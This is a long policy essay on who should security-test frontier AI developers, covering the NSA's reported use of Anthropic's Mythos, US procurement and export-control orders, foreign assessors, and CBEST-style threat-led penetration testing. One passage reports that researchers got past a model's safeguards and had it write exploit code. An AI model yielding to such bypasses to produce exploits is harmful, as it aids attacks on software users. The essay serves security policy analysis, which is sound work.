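On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the whole department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On its face, the order covered the NSA. A month later Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and the NSA was reportedly among the first 40 to receive it. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first used the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later began exploring offensive uses.

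Much of this story comes from people who wouldn't give their names:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos and gave government partners access | An Anthropic executive, in evidence the government didn't rebut |
| Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours | An unnamed official; Senator Warner made a stronger claim in public and attributed it to the NSA's director |
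| The NSA got exceptions allowing it to use Anthropic's models | New York Times reporting |
| The NSA uses Mythos to test American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones | Unnamed current and former officials |
| About six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA | Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times |
| Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 | Press reports, though Anthropic confirmed that it had disabled the model for all customers |

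The official who spoke to the Associated Press added that finding a flaw within hours didn't mean Mythos could exploit it that quickly. The NSA declined to comment. Its deputy director called for access to all models but didn't say which ones the agency uses.

Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations (Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Paganini notes that they may only be setting up and adapting the model (*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, 2026). If the terms for Mythos resemble Anthropic's earlier military terms, the NSA could break into foreign networks without asking the company to drop either of its two limits.

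This may explain why one part of the Pentagon rejected Anthropic while another relied on it. A model that might refuse to run an autonomous weapon can still be excellent at finding software flaws. But Michael's memo called Anthropic a hostile party that might sabotage its own product, which would be a reason to keep its engineers out of the NSA. Nobody has published the terms of the exceptions, and Small Wars Journal calls the arrangement legally murky.

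The NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model, and the company complied by switching it off for everyone. The administration later lifted the restrictions, according to Defense One.

### The purchasing rules in NSPM-11

Trump had signed NSPM-11 a week before that order. Besides covering the security partnerships described earlier, the memorandum changed how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the previous policy had fostered "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Section 4(a) gave the agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers.

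Section 2(c) requires the agencies to ensure, through contract terms "or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a reasonable requirement, but the surest way to meet it is to run the model on government computers, which may mean giving the government a copy of the weights. The developer then has to rely on the government's networks to protect them. Classified networks are among the best defended, but Mythos reportedly found flaws in those too.

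Section 3(b) requires the heads of the security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The NSA's use of Mythos seems to fit those grounds, but nobody has said publicly that the agency has a waiver.

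The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rule's targets as companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and says that observers mostly see the rule as a response to Anthropic. But the rule's text doesn't mention usage limits, define a "pattern", or give the company a hearing. The defence secretary and the intelligence director, who can order contracts terminated under the rule, are also two of the four officials in charge of the security partnerships. A developer that lets in an NSA red team therefore shows its weaknesses to people whose superiors can cancel its contracts.

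A waiver could give an agency even more leverage. If Larkfield can sell to the NSA only under a waiver that expires each year, the company will find it hard to refuse a test or complain about the testers' behavior.

### How buying can distort an assessment

An agency's assessors may soften a grade to keep a model that their colleagues use, as in the Larkfield example. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this for Anthropic. But if the reports of exceptions are right, the agency put its need for a model above a formal finding against the supplier, without publicly explaining how it dealt with the risk. Assessors would also find it more awkward to give a failing grade if the supplier's engineers were in the building.

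A buyer can also use an assessment to pressure or punish a supplier, and the evidence for this is much stronger. The court record contains no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before Trump's and Hegseth's announcements of 27 February. Anthropic had kept the same two limits throughout, but the Pentagon now wanted them removed and the dispute had become public. The Washington court rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, so judges disagree about the motive. But the timing, the choice of author and the quick abandonment of the main technical claim suggest that the conclusion came before the analysis.

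A security assessment would be easier to misuse in this way. Michael had little technical evidence, but a tester who wants to fail a company will find real weaknesses in any large network. Lin could show the flaws in Michael's memo because the government filed the whole record in public, but an NSA report on how to break into Larkfield would be secret.

A customer can also ask for access that makes a model harder to protect. The version of Claude for national security users keeps risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The government has good reasons to hide its secret work from a supplier, but hiding the scores means that only the government can notice if an intruder or a disloyal employee misuses the model.

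However, a buyer suffers when a product is insecure, which gives it a reason to test hard. If China stole the weights of a model the NSA was using, for example, it could study the model and learn how to deceive it. Before the dispute, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and had each new model tested, which supports this view. White House policy also calls for rigorous testing of the AI systems the agencies adopt.

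This argument works well for testing the product. Buyers naturally check whether a model gives reliable answers on their own systems, but those tests reveal little about whether a spy could copy the weights from the developer's data centre. A manager who needs the model this month benefits at once, while a theft might not be discovered for years, and Larkfield's other customers would bear much of the harm.

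### Conflict rules that bind the contractor

American purchasing rules guard against conflicts of interest on the contractor's side. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, contracting officers must look for bidders whose other business could bias their work. A consulting firm generally can't evaluate its own products for an agency without safeguards, and a company that writes the specifications for a system may be barred from supplying it. If the Pentagon hired Larkfield to grade AI models, people would immediately ask whether Larkfield's own models were among them.

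The rules for officials mostly concern personal gain. It is a crime for an official to take part in a decision that affects their own finances or their spouse's. Other rules bar officials from leaking bids, and bar some officials from accepting pay from a contractor soon after handling its contracts. None of these rules would have stopped Michael from assessing Anthropic, because his conflict came from his job.

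A few rules protect against an agency's own bias. Officials normally exclude a bad contractor through debarment, which requires notice and a chance to reply. They may use it only to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. The supply-chain laws let the Pentagon bypass that process. The regulation that assigns the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary keeps it away from the negotiators. But that official also oversees the NSA for the defence secretary, so the regulation doesn't keep the assessment away from a customer.

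### Separating the buyer from the assessor

In a better arrangement for Larkfield, the assessors would set their criteria and finish their grade before contract talks began, or at least without knowing what the negotiators wanted. They would report to somebody with no responsibility for buying or using the model. Larkfield would see the factual findings in draft and have a few days to correct them, which would have been enough to remove the central error from Michael's memo.

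The purchasing office needs only the grade, the conditions Larkfield has to meet and the date of the next test, not the full report. The NSA should be able to buy a model that failed, because an urgent need can justify a risk. But it should record that decision separately, under the name of the official who made it, and leave the grade unchanged. Cleared staff in Congress could then see how often the agency had accepted a risk and why.

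Inside the NSA, this separation would be incomplete because the director oversees both the assessors and the users. A civilian agency would avoid that problem but would still be exposed to pressure from the president. After Trump's post on 27 February, the General Services Administration and the government's personnel office cut off Claude at once, and the Treasury and several others followed within days. Those agencies had no complaint about Anthropic's security, and a civilian assessor under the same president would have found it hard to publish a favourable grade that week.

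## Which state should assess a multinational AI developer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was between a company and its own government. But many of a frontier developer's engineers, investors and customers are foreign, and they have more to lose than domestic ones when one state's intelligence service assesses the company. In June 2026, an American security decision quickly separated Anthropic's foreign employees from their colleagues.

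### The order to keep out foreign nationals

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It did not cover permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

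Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it inform a single company that it needs a licence, because its product might otherwise reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent "is informed" letters to restrict chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

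It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But a customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet wasn't an export.

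The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a weak answer, because the rules on deemed exports leave out the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government has a better case when foreign engineers handle the weights, since giving somebody the weights probably releases technology. A security assessor would also be most interested in those engineers.

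The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic itself tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same exploit, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The administration complained that Anthropic hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

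Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its non-American researchers could no longer work on its best models, and allied organisations lost a tool they used to defend their networks. More than 40 security experts, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, warned that the ban took the best defensive AI away from people trying to fix flaws quickly. The European Commission called the episode a reason to "strengthen its technological sovereignty" (Tech Brew's *A not so fabled hitch*). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but no court appears to have ruled on the order.

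On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June but kept the right to reimpose them. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard against Amazon's technique and promised the government earlier access to new models.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies seem to have had more say in ending it. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported on 29 June that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to sign off on lifting the order. If that is right, the NSA, the agency most likely to assess an American developer, also helped decide whether foreigners could buy that developer's product.

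### Why foreign staff and owners may resist

No developer or employee appears to have publicly refused a security assessment because of the assessor's nationality. Their reluctance is mostly inferred from how vetting and secrecy rules work. The closest public statements are about model releases. Anthropic complained that the June order didn't follow a transparent and fair process. OpenAI, which had limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the White House's request, said that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

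Vetting would probably worry foreign staff first. The American clearance questionnaire asks about relatives and friends abroad, debts, drug use and some mental health conditions. An engineer with parents in China or Iran has good reason to ask who will read the answers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. An engineer on a temporary visa can't easily refuse vetting, because she needs the same government's permission to stay in the country. A company could reduce the problem by running its own checks and telling the agency only who had passed.

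Secrecy rules may also keep the findings from the people who have to act on them. Normally only US citizens can hold a US security clearance, though a foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access. US agencies mark some documents as closed to all foreign nationals, including those of close allies.

Suppose an Indian engineer runs the system that stores Larkfield's weights. The NSA finds that Chinese hackers could break into that system with a method it has seen them use, but the description of the method is secret. Her American deputy reads it and asks her to change a setting, without saying why. She changes it but, not knowing the reason, leaves the same mistake in two other places. Agencies can write a second version of a finding without the secret source, and Larkfield's contract should require one for every repair.

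Foreign staff also have weaker legal protection from American surveillance, especially once they leave the country, so the testers' notes on them matter more.

Owners may worry most about losing customers. In June 2014 the German government said it would drop the American telecoms company Verizon as a supplier, citing concerns raised by the Snowden disclosures. An AI company that stores foreign firms' confidential questions could lose business in the same way if people learned that the NSA had been inside its network. Some customers might prefer a developer that the NSA had tested, because they fear Chinese hackers more than American ones, but nobody seems to have measured which group is larger.

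### Assessors in Britain, France and Brussels

Britain's best-known candidate is its AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023. It tests what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but not whether a spy could break into the company that develops them. AISI isn't an intelligence agency, but GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became AISI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. A test of a company's network would more naturally fall to the NCSC.

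AISI's experience in autumn 2026 suggests how much any British assessor of an American company depends on Washington. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, for the first time, did not give the institute early access. AISI said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)).

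In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models after all. Asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). A British team would need at least as much goodwill to break into an American developer's network.

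In France, ANSSI already audits ministries and operators of critical services. Outsiders can't easily tell whether its teams could imitate a top-priority operation by China or the United States. Since 2025 France has also had a national institute for evaluating AI, which brings ANSSI together with research and measurement bodies. Like AISI, the institute mainly studies models.

The European Commission has legal powers over AI developers but no hackers to test their security. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever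 is higher.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model through access to the model and its source code, but doesn't clearly allow a simulated break-in at the company. The Commission has no intelligence service that would gain from keeping a flaw secret. But a company will be less open with an assessor that can fine it over the findings.

### Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI

**Google DeepMind** has its headquarters in London and belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent. The NSA and the NCSC are the obvious candidates to assess it, and either would learn about the network of a company that handles a large share of the world's email and searches. In October 2013 the Washington Post used the Snowden documents to report that the NSA and GCHQ were jointly copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres abroad. Google's chief legal officer said the company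 was "outraged", and Google encrypted those links. British officials could also use the NCSC's findings to prepare an order like the one the home secretary gave Apple.

DeepMind's staff might object too. Time reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 of them had signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts. The letter was about Google's customers, but some signatories would presumably also dislike having a signals intelligence agency test DeepMind's security.

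Neither agency could easily test the whole company. A British team can test the London office, but it would need consent from Alphabet, and probably from the US government, to attack data centres in the United States. An American team would have the same problem with the London office. If each agency tested only the sites in its own country, both might miss an intruder who stole a London engineer's password and used it on an American server.

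Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, publishes the weights of many of its models, so theft matters mainly for the models it keeps private. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is the natural assessor, and because it doesn't spy, it has no use for the secrets of Mistral's customers. But the French armed forces have an agreement to use Mistral's models, and the state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in Mistral. A failing grade would embarrass the armed forces ministry and reduce the value of the state's investment. France's foreign intelligence service could probably imitate hostile hackers better than ANSSI, but it would also gain access to foreign customers' conversations.

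The NSA would have much to gain from testing Mistral, which American surveillance law treats as foreign. Documents that WikiLeaks published in 2015 indicated the agency had spied on three French presidents and sought details of large French export contracts. Mistral also presents itself as a European alternative to American AI companies, so an NSA assessment could drive away customers who chose it for that reason.

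xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Its investors have included state-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi and two Saudi companies, Kingdom Holding and Humain. American agencies would normally assess xAI, but the Pentagon buys its models and depends on SpaceX to launch satellites, so the assessors would be assessing a supplier that their department can't easily replace.

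Saudi Arabia might also claim a role, because xAI and Humain announced plans in November 2025 for a large data centre there. A Saudi assessor could learn how to access the model weights and government critics' conversations. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee of Twitter (now X, and part of the same group as xAI), of secretly acting as a Saudi agent in a case about access to critics' accounts. He was an American citizen, so a ban on foreign nationals wouldn't have stopped him. The case supports checking all staff for suspicious payments and unnecessary access.

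### Foreign owners and American secrets

The United States already has rules for companies that hold its secrets and have foreign owners. A Pentagon security agency asks whether a foreign owner has the power, used or not, to influence the company in a way that could expose classified information. Companies must report, among other things, foreign holdings of 5% or more of their voting shares. The remedy depends on how much influence the owner has:

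| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| Owns shares but can't appoint a director | The board formally agrees to keep the owner away from secrets |
| Can appoint a director but doesn't control the company | An approved outside director joins the board, and a security committee oversees secret work |
| Controls the company and keeps a voice on the board | Outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives, and the most sensitive secrets may need further approval |
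| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Cleared American citizens run it, while the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few decisions, such as a sale |

These arrangements can work for decades. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, does highly classified work under the third kind of agreement, and its parent can't see much of that work.

An AI developer could use the same method to protect an assessment. A committee of directors with security clearances would receive the full report, while Gulf investors would learn only that the company had a repair plan and what it would cost. The company would log visits and messages between investors and the security staff. A similar arrangement could help Alphabet and DeepMind, although a British assessor would need its own rules for withholding secret findings from an American parent company.

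The rules are only a partial model because they protect the government's secrets from the company's owners but not the company's secrets from the government. Larkfield could have its committee also approve every file that the agency's team takes away. The rules also rely on citizenship, so they would bar the Indian engineer from reading the findings about her own system.

Other countries have ownership rules too. France's ANSSI gives its strictest security label for cloud services only to providers in which no single shareholder from outside the EU holds more than 24% and all such shareholders together hold no more than 39%. A developer with investors on three continents may be unable to meet every government's ownership rules.

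### Four ways to choose the assessor

| | Capability | Conflict of interest | Who can read the findings | Acceptance abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of incorporation | Very high in the United States, uneven elsewhere | High if a signals intelligence agency does the test | Often only that state's citizens | Low |
| State where the weights are stored | Depends on the host, and may miss staff elsewhere | High, because the host could copy or seize the weights | The host, and the company if the host agrees | Low outside the host's allies |
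| Joint assessment by allies | Potentially the highest | Lower only if the allies' interests differ | More nationalities, but also more agencies | Good among the participants |
| Mutual recognition | The original tester's | The original tester's | The tester and the company, while others see a grade | Depends on trust in the tester |

The state where a developer is incorporated has the clearest authority to assess it, and that state's courts can hear the company's complaints. But companies often choose where to incorporate for tax reasons, and choosing the assessor by incorporation could mean either Britain or the United States for DeepMind, a British subsidiary of an American group.

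The location of the model weights is a worse guide. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic typically run their models on American servers while customers use them from abroad. For those companies, storage and incorporation would both select the United States. But a developer with data centres in several countries could move a copy of the weights to get a friendlier assessor, or acquire a hostile one by opening a new data centre. The host state should still inspect the building and its power supply, since it can do so without access to the weights.

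Joint assessment has a precedent in model testing. The British and American AI institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In a security assessment, a second agency could notice if the first left something out. However, the NSA and GCHQ worked together to tap Google's cables, so a close ally may just be another agency that wants the same data. The partner should have different interests and should check the logs and the method without keeping a copy of the working attacks.

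Under mutual recognition, one state tests the developer and others accept the result, so the fewest people learn how to break in. About 30 countries already do this for security products under an arrangement called Common Criteria. Since 2014 they have generally had to accept each other's certificates only at the lower levels of scrutiny, though some European countries go further among themselves. Governments are therefore least willing to rely on one another for the most demanding tests, which a frontier developer needs. A developer's network also changes faster than a finished product, so a grade would need to expire early.

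A combination seems better than any one of these. The assessment should be led by the country where most people with access to the weights work, since a spy is most likely to get in through them. An agency from another country should observe, and other governments could then accept the grade. For Mistral, France's ANSSI could lead while Germany's BSI watched for favouritism towards a company that the French state partly owns. For xAI, an American civilian agency could lead, with help from the NSA on attack methods, and the Gulf states would have no access beyond the buildings they host.

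Choosing a state to assess DeepMind is harder, because the NCSC would probably have to lead and the most obvious observer is American. A third country's agency would be a better check on both, if Google would let it in. The European Commission could treat the resulting grade as evidence that DeepMind protects its models adequately, but it would still need the power to ask its own questions, since neither Britain nor the United States is bound by EU law.

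## Tests run by accredited private firms

A developer can benefit from an intelligence agency's knowledge without letting the agency's hackers into its network. The agency describes how hostile states attack, and a private company carries out a test attack using those methods. Britain has tested large financial firms in roughly this way since 2014, when the Bank of England launched CBEST, which drew on threat intelligence from the government and from approved companies (Bank of England, 2014).

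### How a CBEST test works

The current edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, from 2024, puts the usual length of a test at nine to twelve months. For a bank, the main steps are:

1. The regulator asks the bank to take part and names the services whose failure would do the most harm.
2. A small control group of senior staff proposes which systems to attack. It agrees with the regulator what the testers should try to do, such as copying or altering data. Nobody else at the bank is supposed to know about the test.
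3. The bank hires an accredited threat intelligence company and an accredited testing company.
4. The intelligence company spends about ten weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It writes scenarios based on real hacking groups, and the regulator comments on them.
5. The testers plan and carry out an attack on the bank's live systems over about 14 weeks. The control group can halt it at any time.
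6. The bank writes a repair plan, and the regulator follows the repairs for six to twelve months or longer.

If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg up", such as an ordinary employee's account, so that they still have time to test the inner defences. The regulator must agree, and the testers must record the help in their report.

The Bank of England accredits both kinds of company. They must also belong to CREST, an industry body with an enforceable code of conduct, and employ people with CREST qualifications. A bank that suspects its testers of manipulating the results must report them to CREST. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of warning its defenders, leaving weak systems out of the test or pressing for a more favourable report. The check on banks looks stronger than the check on testers, because complaints about testers go to CREST, which Private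 Banker International describes as an organisation that represents the security industry.

The bank keeps the detailed evidence and removes staff names, machine addresses and configuration details from a report before sending it to the regulator. However, the regulator can ask for drafts and supporting documents, and the guide warns against unnecessary redaction, so the bank can't count on withholding everything.

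GCHQ used to see more than it does now. In some tests under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016), it spent about three weeks reviewing the intelligence company's draft reports, then presented its own findings at a workshop. One of those drafts listed the bank's weak points, including leaked internal information. GCHQ therefore received much of what an attacker would learn from reconnaissance, though it did not access the bank's network.

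The 2024 guide no longer includes that review and doesn't explain why. It mentions GCHQ's defensive arm, the NCSC, in two smaller roles. The regulator checks whether the bank has signed up for the NCSC's free warning service, and the NCSC comments on an anonymised report that combines findings from many banks. The guide doesn't rule out the regulators showing the NCSC an individual bank's report through another channel.

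### What the tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests, in which the testers succeeded with 469 tactics, about 36 per test. The scenarios often imitated highly capable state hackers, but the weaknesses were mostly ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Help desks gave callers new credentials without properly checking who they were. Some firms hadn't separated their software development systems from the ones that run the business, and some had alarms tuned so poorly that they missed the early stages of an attack.

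The Bank didn't publish the number of failed attempts or how often testers reached their final targets, so readers can't tell from the count of successes how hard these firms were to break into. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms to add continuous testing of their own. That criticism applies even more to an AI company, whose network may change substantially between yearly tests.

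The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act made similar tests compulsory for selected financial firms in 2025, normally at least once every three years. The largest banks must use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff for two out of three tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for choosing the firms and the rules for each phase. It also helps authorities in different countries recognise one another's tests, so that a bank doesn't have to repeat the same test. Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) warns that firms may face enforcement action if they don't comply.

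### The same design at an AI company

In Larkfield's case, the NSA could write a description of how Chinese hackers have recently got into cloud companies, which accounts they look for, and how long they wait before copying anything. It could write this for frontier developers in general, without learning how Larkfield's network is laid out. A testing company with cleared staff would then use the description to plan and carry out the test.

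If the NSA wanted to check that the method was realistic, it could watch the team use it on a practice network that held none of Larkfield's data. The NSA shouldn't receive a list of Larkfield's weak points like the ones GCHQ reviewed in 2016. Larkfield would keep the logs and detailed findings. The government would get a short statement of what the team tried, how far it got and when Larkfield would finish the repairs.

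This would keep the NSA away from customers' conversations and from any flaws the testers found, but the agency could still slant its description of the attacker. If the NSA were itself using a flaw in remote-access software, it could leave out that kind of attack, and the testers would never try it. Larkfield should therefore buy a second description from a private intelligence company, as banks do under CBEST, and let the testers use both.

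CBEST also depends on a regulator that can insist on a test and object if a bank leaves out its weakest systems. No American agency has that power over the security of AI companies. In a voluntary test, Larkfield could choose an easy target and announce that it had done well. CISA or an independent auditor could approve the scope instead, but Larkfield would have to agree to that too.

### Federally funded research centres

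The tester could also be a federally funded research and development centre, a research organisation that works almost entirely for the government under a long-term agreement and is usually run by a university or nonprofit. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to give such centres a role under Executive Order 14409. Like other critics of the order, Liu objects that no outside body checks the NSA director's decisions on "covered" models. She wants the Pentagon to appoint qualified centres as third-party assessors, while cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners".

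The proposal concerns tests of what models can do, but much of its reasoning also applies to tests of a company's security. Liu names four suitable centres: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

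These research centres depend on their sponsors, which is a serious problem for the proposal. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so if that centre were chosen, one of the agency's own contractors would be checking its work. The main sponsor of Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute has been the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael held that post when he was both assessing Anthropic and negotiating with it. A centre sponsored by a civilian department, such as one of Homeland Security's, would be a better choice for testing Larkfield.

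### Controls on the test itself

Testers will be close to a file worth stealing wherever they come from, but Larkfield can limit what they take by controlling how they work. No AI company appears to have published results from a test that used all of the controls below, so their likely failures have to be inferred.

The target should be dummy weights, as suggested earlier, so that nobody leaves with a working model. Random numbers make a poor dummy because they don't compress the way real weights do, and monitoring software might treat them differently. Larkfield could instead shuffle the numbers in a real model so thoroughly that it no longer works. The dummy has to sit in the same storage system as the real file, behind the same protections, or the test won't measure how secure the real file is. The team also needs enough time to copy the dummy slowly. Copying two terabytes takes under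 five hours at a gigabit per second, but a careful thief might copy at a hundredth of that speed, which would take more than two weeks.

Testers could work on computers that Larkfield supplies and leave their tools there when they finish. This makes it harder for them to collect intelligence or keep a hidden way back in. But an attack from outside has to arrive over the internet, so Larkfield would need to route it through relay servers that the control group can monitor. If the ordinary defenders recognised those servers, they would know a test was under way. A team that has to leave its tools behind will also be reluctant to bring its best ones, especially if it borrowed them from an agency.

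Larkfield should record everything the testers do, including the contents of their encrypted connections. The logs could reveal a flaw that the team used but left out of its report, or a search through customers' files that had nothing to do with the test. They are useful only if somebody competent reads them. A team skilled enough to imitate a state may also know how to avoid being logged or alter the logs, so the records should go straight to a system that the testers can't reach and be strongly protected afterwards.

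Requiring testers to report every flaw they find addresses the risk that they will keep one for later use. Under CBEST, the intelligence company must immediately tell the control group about any major vulnerability it discovers. Larkfield's contract should extend this duty to the testers who carry out the attacks, and to all flaws, however minor. If a federal research centre does the test, its sponsor may learn of a zero-day and have to send it through the equities process, so the centre should first tell Larkfield and the maker of the flawed product.

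Nobody can prove that a tester has reported everything. Larkfield could plant a few weaknesses and check whether they appear in the report. This would catch careless testers and some dishonest ones, but not a tester who reported every planted weakness and withheld one valuable zero-day.

One person from Larkfield and one from the testing company should have to approve any data before it leaves the building. This rule guards against secret collection and against a single employee on either side taking something. It can fail if the approvers get tired and stop reading what they sign, or if someone hides data inside an innocent-looking report. Larkfield could also abuse its veto to suppress embarrassing evidence, so an outside auditor should settle disagreements.

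When the test ends, the testers delete the data they hold and someone else checks that they have done so. Larkfield can make this easier by encrypting all the test data with a key that it controls and then destroying the key. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups, and reduces the risk that someone will reuse the findings for spying or to prepare a legal order. However, an inspector can examine only the known machines and can't find an unencrypted copy on an undisclosed one.

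### Can private testers do the job?

The most serious objection is that private testers can't attack as well as a state. The CBEST guide acknowledges that its testers have less time than real attackers and must obey the law. It also excludes physical attacks from a normal test, although a spy might well try to bribe an engineer or enter a data centre. Mitch and colleagues compare possible security regimes for AI. They expect the most security from one that uses government penetration testing, and they rank the two that rely on outside assessors lower. Their ranking reflects legal force as well as the testers' skill, so it supports the objection only to a limited extent.

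Larkfield can give a private team a "leg up" by letting it in behind the firewall. The team can then find out what would happen if China had a secret flaw in the firewall, without knowing of one itself. This method can test whether Larkfield would notice an intruder and keep the weights out of reach, but not how easily a state would get past the firewall or whether Larkfield would detect hacking tools that no private company has seen.

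The British results also suggest that private testers can find many weaknesses to fix before a company needs testers with state-level skills. Larkfield would have little reason to expose itself to an intelligence agency to find problems that a private firm could find, such as staff keeping passwords in spreadsheets. Once private teams no longer find such problems, a government team would have more to add, and Larkfield could ask it to test only the defences that private teams couldn't get past.

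Many of the best private testers learned their trade at intelligence agencies. Larkfield could ask the testing company to disclose its staff's past employers and exclude anyone who left an agency recently or still works for one part-time. But a strict ban on people with agency ties would exclude many of the most skilled testers. Testers with security clearances also depend on the government, even if they never worked at an agency, because they could lose their jobs if it withdrew their clearance. They may therefore be reluctant to complain if an official informally asks what they saw.

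Private testers also need their clients' business. A testing firm that embarrasses Larkfield may not get the next contract, and other developers may hear about it. CBEST reduces this pressure by not giving a pass or fail. The regulators also strongly encourage banks to change testers between tests, and plan to ask for reasons when a bank doesn't. For an AI company, changing testers adds a security risk, since each new team is another group of people who know how to break in.

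A better solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to assign the testers. The testers would then have little reason to please a particular developer. The body would also have to be independent of the intelligence agencies, which could otherwise use the assignments to place people they trusted inside the companies.
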